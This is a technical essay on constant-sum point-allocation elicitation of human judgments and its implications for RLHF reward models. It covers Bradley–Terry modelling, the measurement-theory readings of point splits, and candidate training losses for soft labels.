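# Constant-sum elicitation of human judgments and its effect on learned reward functions

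## How human judgments become a reward function, and where a budget enters

Constant-sum elicitation asks people how they value several options. Each person divides a fixed total of points, chips or credits among the options, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Collewet and Koster (2023), in *Preference estimation from point allocation experiments*, trace the method to psychologists of the 1940s and 1950s, who used it to rate the intensity of stimuli. They describe its later use by marketing researchers, who gave people chips to spread over products, and by health economists, who asked people to divide donor livers among patients.

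Developers of language models also ask people for preferences, but they usually ask the simpler question of which of two responses is better. This pairwise choice doesn't record the margin, or how much better the preferred response is. A constant-sum question would record the margin with every answer. The difference this could make depends on how training uses the judgments.

### From judgments to rewards

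Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method for training a language model on human preferences. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect people's judgments of its responses, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model is normally also a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response.

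Something has to connect those numbers to the judgments, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians first applied to contests between players. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

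The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Solving the formula for the gap gives the log-odds of winning, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. A response that wins 50% of the time has a gap of 0 over its rival, one that wins 90% of the time has a gap of about 2.2, and one that wins 99% of the time has a gap of about 4.6.

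The probability $P$ in this formula can be interpreted in more than one way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from one set of assumptions. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator (the person who judges) adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator then picks the response with the higher total, with no randomness. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is Bradley–Terry, and $P$ is the share of annotators who would pick $y_1$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also define $P$ as a share of annotators. But Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the individual comparison instead, so we can't tell from the formula whether a 90% win rate comes from disagreement among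 people or from inconsistent choices by the same person.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss over all the recorded pairs. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. Training on a single win alone would therefore increase the gap without limit. In practice, the gap stays smaller because the same network weights have to fit all the other pairs, and because training commonly makes only one pass through the data.

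If many annotators judged every pair, win rates would determine the gaps between responses, but this rarely happens. According to Sun and colleagues, a typical dataset with N responses has only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with only one other, once. They contrast this with public chatbot leaderboards, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons and each took part in over 26,000 on average. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by exception, collected judgments from many annotators on each pair of responses to open-ended questions, and on some pairs their judgments were spread almost evenly over all the options. Halpern and colleagues note that even when a pair has several judgments, developers often keep only the majority's answer.

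The data record which response won each comparison, not how often it would win if the comparison were repeated. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. If accurate medical answers beat inaccurate ones in a thousand different pairs, the model can learn a large reward gap between the two kinds of answer even though it saw each pair once. That gap reflects how *consistently* people prefer one kind of answer, which may or may not track how much they care about the difference.

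The last step is where the size of the gap has consequences. Halpern and colleagues give the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from, and KL measures how far the first has moved from the second. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 2.2 makes the better response about nine times as likely relative to the worse one as it was before, and a gap of 4.4 about 81 times.

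Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. For example, a developer can sample several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Sun and colleagues argue that any reward that puts the responses in the right order is good enough for this purpose. A new question format that changed only the gaps would therefore not change which response the developer keeps.

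### Where the budget can bind

In Collewet and Koster's notation, a constant-sum question asks a person to allocate $Q$ points to $J$ options so that $q_1 + \dots + q_J = Q$. Any $J-1$ of these numbers determine the remaining one. Some market researchers ask a different question, in which people spread the points over the attributes of one product. Annotation software already offers the constant-sum format. Potato's documentation page *Constant Sum / Points Allocation* describes a form with a running balance, in which annotators must allocate the exact total. In reward modelling, the budget could be applied in three places, and the choice of place matters more than the size of the total.

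The simplest budget covers two responses to one prompt. The annotator splits the points between them, for example 70 to 30, so the answer has only one free number. Most studies of point allocation use two options.

Annotators can also divide a budget among several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which Lambert notes gives 6 to 36 pairs. Dividing a fixed number of points among nine responses would add eight independent numbers to that ranking, but it would take more effort, and Potato's documentation advises against using more than five to seven options. The psychologist Comrey argued in 1950 that having only two options makes the task easier, but Collewet and Koster cite two later comparisons that found no systematic difference in the answers.

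In both of these arrangements, the annotator gets a separate budget for each prompt. Allocating more to one prompt doesn't leave less for another, so the answers contain no direct comparison between prompts. A direct comparison requires a single budget shared across several prompts, with the annotator deciding how much of it each improvement deserves.

The closest precedents come from voting research. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, asked Californians to distribute 100 points over four ballot propositions according to how important each was to them, separately from which side they were on. They treat the common total as a normalisation, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, contrast the abundance of ratings with the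 scarcity of a budget. Rating scales let a person give every item an extreme score, which a budget prevents.

Quadratic pricing is a variant of the cross-prompt budget. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) studies the version in which each voter has a fixed number of credits for several yes-or-no decisions and pays $v^2$ credits for $v$ votes on any one of them. Quarfoot and colleagues gave people 100 credits for ten policy proposals, so four votes on the first proposal cost 16 credits and left 84 for the other nine. Since the $v$-th vote costs $2v-1$ credits, each further vote on the same item costs more than the last, which discourages people from putting everything on one issue. These experiments used policies, which people often already have opinions about. In reward modelling, the item to vote on would be "replace the worse response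 by the better one on this prompt", and annotators may find it stranger to allocate credits to that.

### One example in four formats

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with a medical error and some matters of style, and a version of their example shows what each format keeps. On the medical prompt, a parent asks how much paracetamol a five-year-old can take; one response gives a safe dose and the other a dangerous one. On the style prompt, someone asks why there are tides. Both responses are correct and one reads a little better. Suppose the annotator spots the overdose and cares about it far more than about the prose. The answers might look like this:

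| Format | Medical prompt | Style prompt | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Safe response wins | Smoother response wins | Every margin |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 4 | Differences beyond the ends of the scale |
| Point split, 100 points per prompt | 98 to 2 | 60 to 40 | How good the responses are overall; any link between prompts |
| 100 credits over both prompts | 95 on the correction | 5 on the improvement | How much is at stake in the set as a whole |

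Under pairwise choice the two prompts produce identical records, and the loss initially has the same gradient with respect to both reward gaps. More data would not necessarily help. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same gap. In their example, one model wins a medical prompt worth 100 units of value and its rival wins two minor prompts worth 0.2 units each, so counting wins favours the rival by two to one.

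The ratings separate the prompts, with differences of 4 and 1, and show that three of the four responses are good. But the bottom score on a sample scale in Lambert's book covers anything incorrect or unhelpful, so a dangerous dose and a non-answer could both get a 1.

A point split doesn't record the overall quality of the responses, so two excellent responses and two terrible ones can both be split 50 to 50. The split also can't go beyond 100 to 0, and the annotator isn't told to use the points the same way on both prompts. Someone who is certain that the smoother explanation of tides is better might well write 95 to 5 there too.

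With one budget for both prompts, that annotator has to weigh the smoother prose against the overdose when dividing the credits. The drawback is that a prompt's credits also depend on which other prompts are in the set. In a set with nine other dangerous errors, the overdose might get 10 credits instead of 95, while two trivial style prompts in a set of their own would share the full 100. Zero credits is also ambiguous, because the annotator may see no difference, or may see a small one and prefer to use the credits elsewhere.

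Quadratic pricing, under which n votes cost n² credits, changes the numbers again. Ten votes for the medical correction would use all 100 credits. Nine cost 81 and leave 19, enough for four votes on style. An annotator who spends what is left this way records 9 to 4, much flatter than 95 to 5, without caring any more about style than before. Anyone who fits a reward model to such votes has to know the pricing rule and guess how people respond to it.

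### What a 90 to 10 split could express

A split of 90 to 10 could mean that the first response is much better, that the annotator is 90% sure it is better, or that the annotator expects nine people in ten to choose it. Measurement theorists have formal versions of these readings, which can lead to different splits for the same pair of responses. An annotator with no medical training might be only 60% sure which of two doses is safe, but know that the difference between them is enormous. The same person can be certain that one explanation of tides reads better and think it hardly matters. Someone who likes jokes in an explanation may be sure of their own preference and still expect half of all readers to disagree.

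The readings tend to be correlated, which makes them hard to separate in data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared responses on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The "slightly better" answers were the inconsistent ones, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if people waver most where they see little difference.

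A person's certainty is a poor guide to whether others will agree, at least for aesthetic judgments. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, one annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 89.7% of them, but different annotators agreed on only 66.9% on average. Such a consistent annotator could honestly report being 90% sure of choices that a third of their colleagues would reverse. *WorldJen* labels its answers as confidence levels, although the scale runs from "slightly" to "much better", which sounds like intensity of preference.

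The main question about a constant-sum format is whether it changes the learned reward or only the noise in it, and the answer depends on which reading is right. Suppose 90 to 10 is a good estimate of how many people would choose the first response. Then enough pairwise choices would produce the same 90%, Bradley–Terry would give the same gap of 2.2, and the split would only reduce the number of annotators needed. Hauser and Shugan made a roughly similar claim in *Intensity Measures of Consumer Preference* (1980), which argued that each question about intensity could yield more information, allowing more accurate models or shorter surveys.

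If the split expresses how strongly an annotator prefers one response, no number of pairwise choices would reproduce it. The overdose and the clumsy prose could both lose every comparison and still deserve very different gaps. Whitfill and Slocum defend the stronger claim that no number of choices alone can settle trade-offs between prompts, because two people can make the same choice on every prompt and still weigh the prompts differently. A fresh budget for each prompt may not fix that, since annotators may use their 100 points differently from one prompt to the next.

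The format could also make the reward worse. If annotators favour round numbers, write 50 when they don't know, or assign leftover credits just to use them up, those habits affect the gaps too, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not average them out.

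## Measurement theory: what a split of points can mean

Point splits come from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as weight and loudness. Metfessel proposed a version in 1947 for reporting comparisons as numbers, Comrey presented one in 1950 as a way to measure ratios, and Torgerson developed the theory in a 1958 textbook. Torgerson's encyclopedia article *Scaling* describes the task as one in which a person divides 100 points between two stimuli so that the ratio of the points matches the ratio of the sensations.

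Market researchers later used the method for brands, but that use doesn't establish what the points measure. In 1978 Silk and Urban applied Torgerson's equations to people's point allocations and used the results to predict purchases. Two years later Hauser and Shugan classified the assumptions a researcher could make about what people do when they allocate points. Collewet and Koster organise their review around that classification and add an interpretation from economics, in which the points are probabilities.

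### Five readings of the same answer

A person divides $Q$ points between two options, giving $q_A$ to A and $q_B$ to B. The options are worth $V_A$ and $V_B$ to that person.

| Reading | Equation | What 75 to 25 means |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | $q_A > q_B$ exactly when $V_A > V_B$ | A is better |
| Stochastic | $P(A \succ B) = q_A / Q$ | A would win three out of four choices |
| Interval | $V_A - V_B = k\,(q_A - q_B)$ | A leads by 50 units |
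| Ratio | $V_A / V_B = q_A / q_B$ | A is worth three times as much as B |
| Log-ratio | $V_A - V_B = \ln(q_A / q_B)$ | The person expects to choose A with 75% probability |

Under the ordinal reading, 75 to 25 means the same as 51 to 49. Researchers who distrust the numbers can always use this reading. Linley and Hughes did so in 2013, when they reduced people's splits of a health budget to which of two patient groups, if either, each person favoured.

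For the stochastic reading, Hauser and Shugan treat each point as a separate choice with the same probability of going to A, so the best estimate of that probability is A's share of the points. Taken literally, this means a larger budget makes the estimate more precise, even though the person still answers only one question. If 100 points were 100 independent choices, a share of 75% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and a budget of 1,000 points would reduce it to about 1.4.

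The interval reading is common in health economics. Skedgel and Regier, for example, treat the difference in budget shares as proportional to the difference in underlying value. Collewet and Koster note that most health studies using this equation don't specify a model of how people arrive at their answers. Ubel and Loewenstein analysed their data on donor livers both by differences and by ratios.

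Torgerson himself interpreted a split of points as a ratio of values. This interpretation requires a meaningful zero, since "three times as good" makes sense only if some response would be worth nothing. It also requires every value to be positive. A response that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine is arguably worse than no answer, and no ratio of points can express that.

The log-ratio reading comes from economists who ask people how likely they would be to choose each option. Blass, Lach and Manski argued in 2010 that a survey description always leaves out details that would matter in a real choice, so respondents report the chance that each option would turn out best once they knew those details. If the missing details have the distribution that logit models assume, the log-odds of the split equal the difference in value. Respondents report their own uncertainty in the log-ratio reading,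 whereas in the stochastic reading the researcher infers probabilities from inconsistent behaviour.

The interval and ratio readings also differ on how good qualities combine. If a split depends only on the features that differ between the two options, as Hauser and Shugan assumed, then the features' contributions add under the interval reading and multiply under the ratio reading. For example, under the interval reading, better prose would add as much value to a wrong explanation of tides as to a correct one, while under the ratio reading it would add more to the correct one.

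### A test on three options

A single split is compatible with all five readings, but three splits among three options may not be. Suppose an annotator splits A against B 75 to 25, and B against C also 75 to 25. The readings differ on what should happen when the same annotator compares A with C:

- On the ordinal reading, A should get more than 50 points.
- On the interval reading, A leads B by 50 and B leads C by 50, so A leads C by 100. The only split with that difference is 100 to 0.
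- On the ratio reading, A is worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much as C, which gives 90 to 10.
- On the log-ratio reading, the differences are ln 3 each and add to ln 9, which also gives 90 to 10.

If the stochastic reading assumes only that the annotator has some complete ranking in mind at each choice, and that the ranking varies from one choice to the next, then A could beat C anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time. A narrower prediction requires a model of the randomness. Bradley–Terry predicts a split of 90 to 10. Thurstone's older model, which uses normal distributions, predicts 91 to 9, and *Scaling* treats the two models as interchangeable for practical purposes.

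According to *Scaling*, the constant-sum method is the only ratio method with a built-in check of this kind. Five options form ten pairs but have only four independent ratios, so six of the ten splits can serve as checks.

The check works best on lopsided splits. If both splits were 60 to 40, the ratio reading would predict 69 to 31 for A over C and the interval reading 70 to 30, too close for any annotator's answer to distinguish them. If both were 75 to 25, the check would still work with some rounding. An annotator who rounds to the nearest 5 could write 75 for anything from 72.5 to 77.5, so the ratio reading would predict between about 87 and 92 points for A, while the interval reading would predict at least 95.

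A reward-modelling dataset in which each response appears in only one pair contains no triples, so developers would have to collect the extra splits on purpose. Torgerson also warned that people recognise complex stimuli and remember their earlier answers. An annotator who remembers the first two splits might calculate the third from them. Giving the three questions to different annotators avoids this, but then differences in how they use the points affect the result. *On Statistical Testing for Intransitivity in Multiattribute Consumer Preference Surveys* found that, in one popular survey structure, tests of whether preferences are ordinal, interval or ratio often bias the analysis that follows, so using such tests to choose an equation is also risky.

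An annotator might also answer 80 to 20 for A over C, which fits neither 90 to 10 nor 100 to 0 but needn't be a mistake. In *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, Gerasimou (2019) recalls an objection by the economist Paul Samuelson, who saw "absolutely no a priori reason" for intensities of preference to add up as distances along a line do. Gerasimou proposes a weaker condition, that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C should be at least as strong as each of the other two. In this example, any split that gives A at least 75 points would satisfy it.

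Stretching the scale so that 80 to 20 counts as twice the lead of 75 to 25 could make the 80 to 20 answer fit a single value for each option. But Gerasimou gives a pattern over four options that no stretching can make fit. Someone prefers A to B more than B to C, and B to C more than C to D, yet prefers B to D more than A to C. If each option had a single value, A's lead over B would exceed C's lead over D, and adding B's lead over C to both sides would make A's lead over C larger than B's lead over D.

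A reward model gives each response one number, so its reward gaps always add up, whether or not the annotators' intensities do. If a developer fitted rewards to the splits 75 to 25, 75 to 25 and 80 to 20, using the shares as soft labels, the best fit would miss all three, giving about 70 to 30, 70 to 30 and 85 to 15.

### The ceiling on interval answers

Under the interval reading, two steps in the example span the whole scale. If a fourth option D loses to C by another 75 to 25, A should lead D by 150 points. With a total of 100, that would require a split of 125 to −25.

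More generally, the leads between neighbours in a ranking can't add up to more than 100 points. The annotators for InstructGPT ranked up to nine responses per prompt. Nine responses have eight leads between neighbours, so the average lead could be at most 12.5 points, or a split of about 56 to 44. To leave enough room, an annotator would need to see the whole set before making the first split. Someone who has already written 75 to 25 for both A over B and B over C has to write 100 to 0 for both A over C and A over D, which loses the difference between C and D.

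The ratio reading can represent longer chains of preferences, because each step multiplies the ratio instead of using up a fixed number of points. A over D would be 27 to 1, or about 96 to 4. The most lopsided split in whole points that still gives both options something is 99 to 1, which can represent four steps of three to one but not five. A split of 100 to 0 implies an infinite ratio.

### A respondent who spends points

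Collewet and Koster also derive the interval equation from a model of what the respondent is trying to do. They treat the points as something to spend, like a consumer's budget, and not as a report of value. Their respondent chooses the allocation that maximises

$$U = \sum_j \left( q_j V_j - \tfrac{1}{2} q_j^2 \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_j = Q.$$

One more point on option $j$ adds about $V_j - q_j$ to the total, so an option becomes less attractive as points accumulate on it. The respondent does best by moving points around until the gain from one more point is the same for every option. Call that common gain $\lambda$. Then $q_j = V_j - \lambda$, and because the points must sum to $Q$, with $J$ options,

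$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_j V_j - Q}{J}.$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every option, subtracting one allocation from another cancels it and leaves $q_j - q_k = V_j - V_k$, the interval rule. If A is worth 100 and B is worth 50, then $\lambda$ is 25 and the respondent allocates 75 points to A and 25 to B.

The constraint fixes the sum of the points but allows negative values. Suppose C is worth 0 and the respondent divides 100 points among all three options at once. The formula gives 83.3 to A, 33.3 to B and −16.7 to C. A respondent can't go below zero, so the best available allocation is 75, 25 and 0. An analyst who applied the interval rule to those numbers would put B's lead over C at 25, half its true size.

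Researchers could also test the model with only two options by doubling the budget to 200 points. Under the model, a split of 75 to 25 should become 125 to 75, because the extra points go equally to both options and the difference stays at 50. Under the ratio reading, it should become 150 to 50. People who think in percentages would presumably also give 150 to 50, whatever they mean by their points, so an unchanged difference would be the more informative result.

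Collewet and Koster chose the squared term so that the model would produce an equation already in use. The derivation therefore shows only that a maximising respondent could follow the interval rule, not that people do.

With a different utility function they reach the log-ratio equation. Let $q_j$ now be shares that sum to 1, and replace the squared term with $-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$, the entropy of the split, which is largest when the shares are equal. The best allocation becomes

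$$q_k = \frac{e^{V_k}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{q_j}{q_k} = V_j - V_k.$$

They interpret the entropy term as a taste for variety. Someone who splits 75 to 25 between a plain explanation and one with a joke may be quite sure that they want a joke about a quarter of the time. The model includes no uncertainty, yet its equation is the same one Blass and colleagues derived from uncertainty about missing details.

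The RLHF objective has the same form when $\beta = 1$ and the starting model gives all the options equal probability, because the KL term then equals a constant minus the entropy. If annotators split points to express a taste for variety, they are already indicating how often the language model should give each response.

### Why equal algebra doesn't make an intensity a probability

On the ratio reading, A's share of the points is $V_A/(V_A + V_B)$. Define the reward as the logarithm of value, $r = \ln V$, and this becomes

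$$\frac{q_A}{Q} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a share of points where the win probability used to be. *Scaling* makes the same substitution in the other direction, starting from Bradley–Terry strengths and taking logarithms to get a scale of differences. In the three-option example the values are 9, 3 and 1, and the rewards are 2.2, 1.1 and 0.

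A developer could therefore use point splits as soft labels in an ordinary reward-modelling loss, but point ratios and Bradley–Terry gaps come from different sources. Torgerson distinguished between models that infer distances from the variability of people's choices and models that take distances from the numbers people give. A Bradley–Terry gap is large when people rarely reverse a choice, whereas a point ratio is large when someone reports that one thing is much better than another.

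The overdose and clumsy-prose examples showed that intensity of preference and choice probability can differ widely. Gerasimou gives an example with money, adapted from Davidson and Marschak (1959). Everyone would choose \$5 over nothing and \$5,000 over nothing, so a theory that equates intensity with choice probability implies that the two sums are equally good. The usual response is to assume that no choice is ever certain, which avoids the problem without solving it.

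An annotator who considers A three times as good as B may split the points 75 to 25 but choose A every time. Training on those repeated choices would keep increasing the reward gap, whereas training on soft labels of 0.75 would hold it at 1.1.

If the splits really are ratios of value, taking logarithms also makes unequal gains equal. A is then worth 9 units, B 3 and C 1, so moving from C to B gains 2 units and moving from B to A gains 6, but both steps add the same reward. Consider a language model that gives A half the time and C half the time, and another that always gives B. The first produces 5 units of value on average and the second 3, but their average rewards are both 1.1. Training that maximises average reward would not favour either. This is a distortion if "three times as good" describes a real quantity, but not if it is only a way of talking.

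Passing the three-option test doesn't establish the size of the gaps either. Suppose one annotator exaggerates, so that the ratio of the points is the square of the ratio of the values. The ratios still multiply correctly along a chain, so every triple passes, but all the log-odds are doubled. *Scaling* raises the same issue for choice data, which may determine the strengths only up to an exponent that the theorist sets by definition. A developer could correct for the exaggeration by halving every reward if all annotators exaggerated in this way, but no single adjustment works for all of them if only some do.

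### Whether people judge ratios at all

All of this assumes that people can tell a ratio from a difference when they compare two things, which Torgerson came to doubt. Scales from ratio judgments and scales from difference judgments tend to be related roughly by a logarithm, and in 1961 he conjectured that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli. On this view, they report that relation as a difference when asked how much heavier one weight is than another, and as a ratio when asked how many times heavier it is. He concluded that a researcher who calls the relation a ratio or a difference is making "a decision, not a discovery".

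Early experiments couldn't test the conjecture because they compared many stimuli with one fixed standard, which puts ratios and differences in the same order. When both members of the pair vary, the two orders can conflict. For example, 4 to 1 is a bigger ratio than 7 to 3 but a smaller difference. People who can judge both should therefore rank some pairs differently when asked for ratios than when asked for differences.

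Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, ran this test on likeableness, which is closer to response quality than weights are. Twenty-three students compared the likeableness of people described by a single adjective, such as "sincere" or "clumsy". They judged the same 28 pairs by difference, on a nine-point scale, and by ratio, with 100 standing for equal. The two sets of answers put the pairs in nearly the same order. The likeableness values that best explained the ratio answers implied that "sincere" and "excited" differ more than "thrifty" and "mean" do, but when the students judged differences directly, most rated the difference between "thrifty" and "mean" as larger.

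The students then compared one pair with another, for example by judging the ratio between two differences. In these comparisons, they behaved as if they could compute both ratios and differences. But when asked for the difference between two ratios, they seemed to judge the difference between two differences instead. Hagerty and Birnbaum concluded that people compare two stimuli by subtraction and can form a true ratio only when there is a natural zero, which a difference in likeableness between two people has but likeableness itself may not.

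Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, extended the case for one operation to nine experiments, on heaviness, loudness, pitch, darkness, likeableness and how far east or west American cities lie. The rival view was that people perform two operations but distort the numbers they report. The psychologists Rule and Curtis had found that reported numbers follow a power of subjective values, with an average exponent of 1.47. With that exponent, the one-operation model fitted better in all nine experiments. The two-operation model fitted nearly as well only with exponents above 3, far outside the range Rule and Curtis had found. At such exponents, the two models' predictions barely differ.

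Birnbaum also explained why ratio answers can pass a ratio test even if people only subtract. If the number someone reports is an exponential function of a subjective difference, equal differences produce equal ratios, and the ratios multiply along a chain as they should. In the city experiments, the answers fitted a ratio model well even though it makes little sense to ask how many times more easterly Philadelphia is than San Francisco.

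The exponential seems to come from the instructions. They listed example answers in equal ratios, doubling from one eighth up to eight times, and people apparently used these as labels for equally spaced steps. Veit showed people the same grey papers with two different sets of examples. The largest average answer was 531 when the examples stopped at 400, and 735 when they went up to 800.

Birnbaum, a party to the dispute, reports the replies. Rule and Curtis simulated people who use two operations and argued that an analysis could wrongly find only one. Veit answered that they hadn't used her method, which does identify both operations in their simulated data. Line length appears to be an exception, since Parker, Schneider and Kanow found that people judge both ratios and differences of length. Birnbaum suggests that this is because a length is itself a difference between two endpoints, and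 so has a natural zero.

Hagerty and Birnbaum concede that a theory with ratios throughout could reproduce the order of their data equally well. They reject that theory as more complicated, because it would need two scales of likeableness within a single task to explain the judged ratios of differences. So the evidence for subtraction depends on the assumption that a stimulus has the same subjective value in every task. That assumption seems reasonable for adjectives, but without it Torgerson's indeterminacy returns. In *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, Narens (2006) distinguishes a strong form of measurement, in which "three times" means a ratio of three, from a weak form, in which it may stand for some other ratio. *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison* (2019) re-examines the conjecture.

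None of the nine experiments used a fixed total, so they apply to point splits only by analogy. If the analogy holds, it supports using the log-odds rather than the raw ratio. An annotator who converts perceived differences into points roughly exponentially would write 75 to 25, 75 to 25 and 90 to 10. The log-odds of those splits would recover the equal differences behind them. The reward would then track the annotator's impression of quality, and taking logarithms of a true value would no longer be a concern.

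The effect of the examples is more troubling, because annotation guidelines usually include them. One team's guidelines might illustrate a clear improvement with a 70 to 30 split and another's with 90 to 10. Two groups of annotators with identical opinions could then produce log-odds that differ by a factor of about 2.6, and each group could still pass the three-option test.

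## Statistical theory: fitting a reward model to point splits and ties

Training a reward model on point splits requires a loss, a formula that computes the error training tries to reduce from each split and the model's current rewards. The loss determines which reward gap fits a split of 75 to 25, so choosing a loss means choosing how to interpret the split. Below, $q$ is the share of points given to response $y_1$, and $d$ is the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to $d$. Training moves $d$ against the gradient, so a negative gradient increases $d$.

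### Losses for a single split

| Loss | Formula | Gradient | Gap at the minimum | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with a soft label | $-q\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-d)$ | $\sigma(d) - q$ | $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ | $q$ is the probability of choosing $y_1$ |
| Regression on log-odds | $\frac12\left(d - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2$ | $d - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ | $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ | The log-odds of the split are the difference in value |
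| Squared error on point differences | $\frac12\big(d - k(2q-1)\big)^2$ | $d - k(2q-1)$ | $k(2q-1)$ | The difference in points is proportional to the difference in value |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | $-\ln\sigma(d - m(q))$ | $-\sigma(m(q) - d)$ | None | $y_1$ leads by at least $m(q)$ |
| Bradley–Terry with a weight | $-w(q)\ln\sigma(d)$ | $-w(q)\,\sigma(-d)$ | None | A lopsided split deserves more influence on training |

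The last two rows are for pairs in which $y_1$ got more points.

Cross-entropy and log-odds regression lead to the same reward gap for a single split, but a mistaken split affects them differently. If the model currently gives both responses the same reward, a 99 to 1 split produces about five times the gradient of a 60 to 40 split under cross-entropy (0.49 against 0.10), and about eleven times under log-odds regression (4.60 against 0.41). The cross-entropy gradient can't exceed 1 in size, so a careless 99 distorts the fit less than it would under log-odds regression.

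The bigger disagreement is between log-odds and point differences. Moving from 95 to 99 points adds about 1.65 to the log-odds but only 0.08 to the difference in shares. Moving from 50 to 54 also adds 0.08 to the difference in shares, but only 0.16 to the log-odds. Setting $k = 2$ makes the two scales agree near an even split:

| Split | Gap from log-odds | Gap from point differences, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
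| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 75 to 25 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 95 to 5 | 2.94 | 1.80 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 1.96 |
| 100 to 0 | Infinite | 2.00 |

If annotators rarely go beyond a 75 to 25 split, either loss gives similar rewards. The choice matters for serious errors such as the overdose. With $\beta = 1$ in the RLHF objective and log-odds rewards, training multiplies the better response's odds by 19 if it received 95 points and by 99 if it received 99. With point differences, those factors are only about 6 and about 7.

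Margins and weights come from practice with graded answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The developers of HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded comparisons, multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) justifies the margin with a noise model. If each reward has independent Gumbel noise, the probability that $y_1$'s noisy reward leads by more than $m$ is $\sigma(d - m)$, and minimising the margin loss maximises this probability. For a single answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, with or without a margin, so the best gap is finite only when annotators disagree. If 90% of annotators prefer $y_1$ and every answer has a margin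 of 1, whichever response it favours, the best gap is 3.1, compared with 2.2 without the margin.

Weighting the answers for a pair changes the best gap only if the weights differ. If seven annotators slightly prefer one response (weight 1) and three strongly prefer the other (weight 3), the best gap is $\ln(7/9) \approx -0.25$, so the minority's choice gets the higher reward.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) puts the weight inside the logistic function instead, with the loss $-\ln\sigma\big((2q-1)d\big)$. The paper applies this loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model and uses the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. The motivation is that accurate reward gaps can be too small to be useful. In a toy problem with 100 actions, the training data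 had one peak among low-reward actions and another among high-reward ones. Cross-entropy on soft labels fitted the preferences accurately but left the most likely action in the low-reward peak, while the weighted loss moved it to the high-reward peak. Scaling up all the accurate rewards enough would also favour the high-reward actions, so the example depends as much on how far the model moves from its starting point as on the loss.

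Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and hand-picked soft labels lack any model of how people choose a grade. Point splits partly avoid this, because the annotator supplies the number, but the developer still has to decide what reward gap it stands for. Their own proposal, the ordered logit, learns that from the data. Applied to splits, it would sort them into ordered bands, such as 51 to 60 points and 61 to 75. The model assumes that an annotator's answer falls in band $k$ or lower with probability $\sigma(\zeta_k - d)$, and training fits the thresholds $\zeta_k$ together with the rewards. An answer between thresholds $\zeta_{k-1}$ and $\zeta_k$ has the gradient

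$$1 - \sigma(\zeta_k - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - d),$$

which is zero when the gap is halfway between them.

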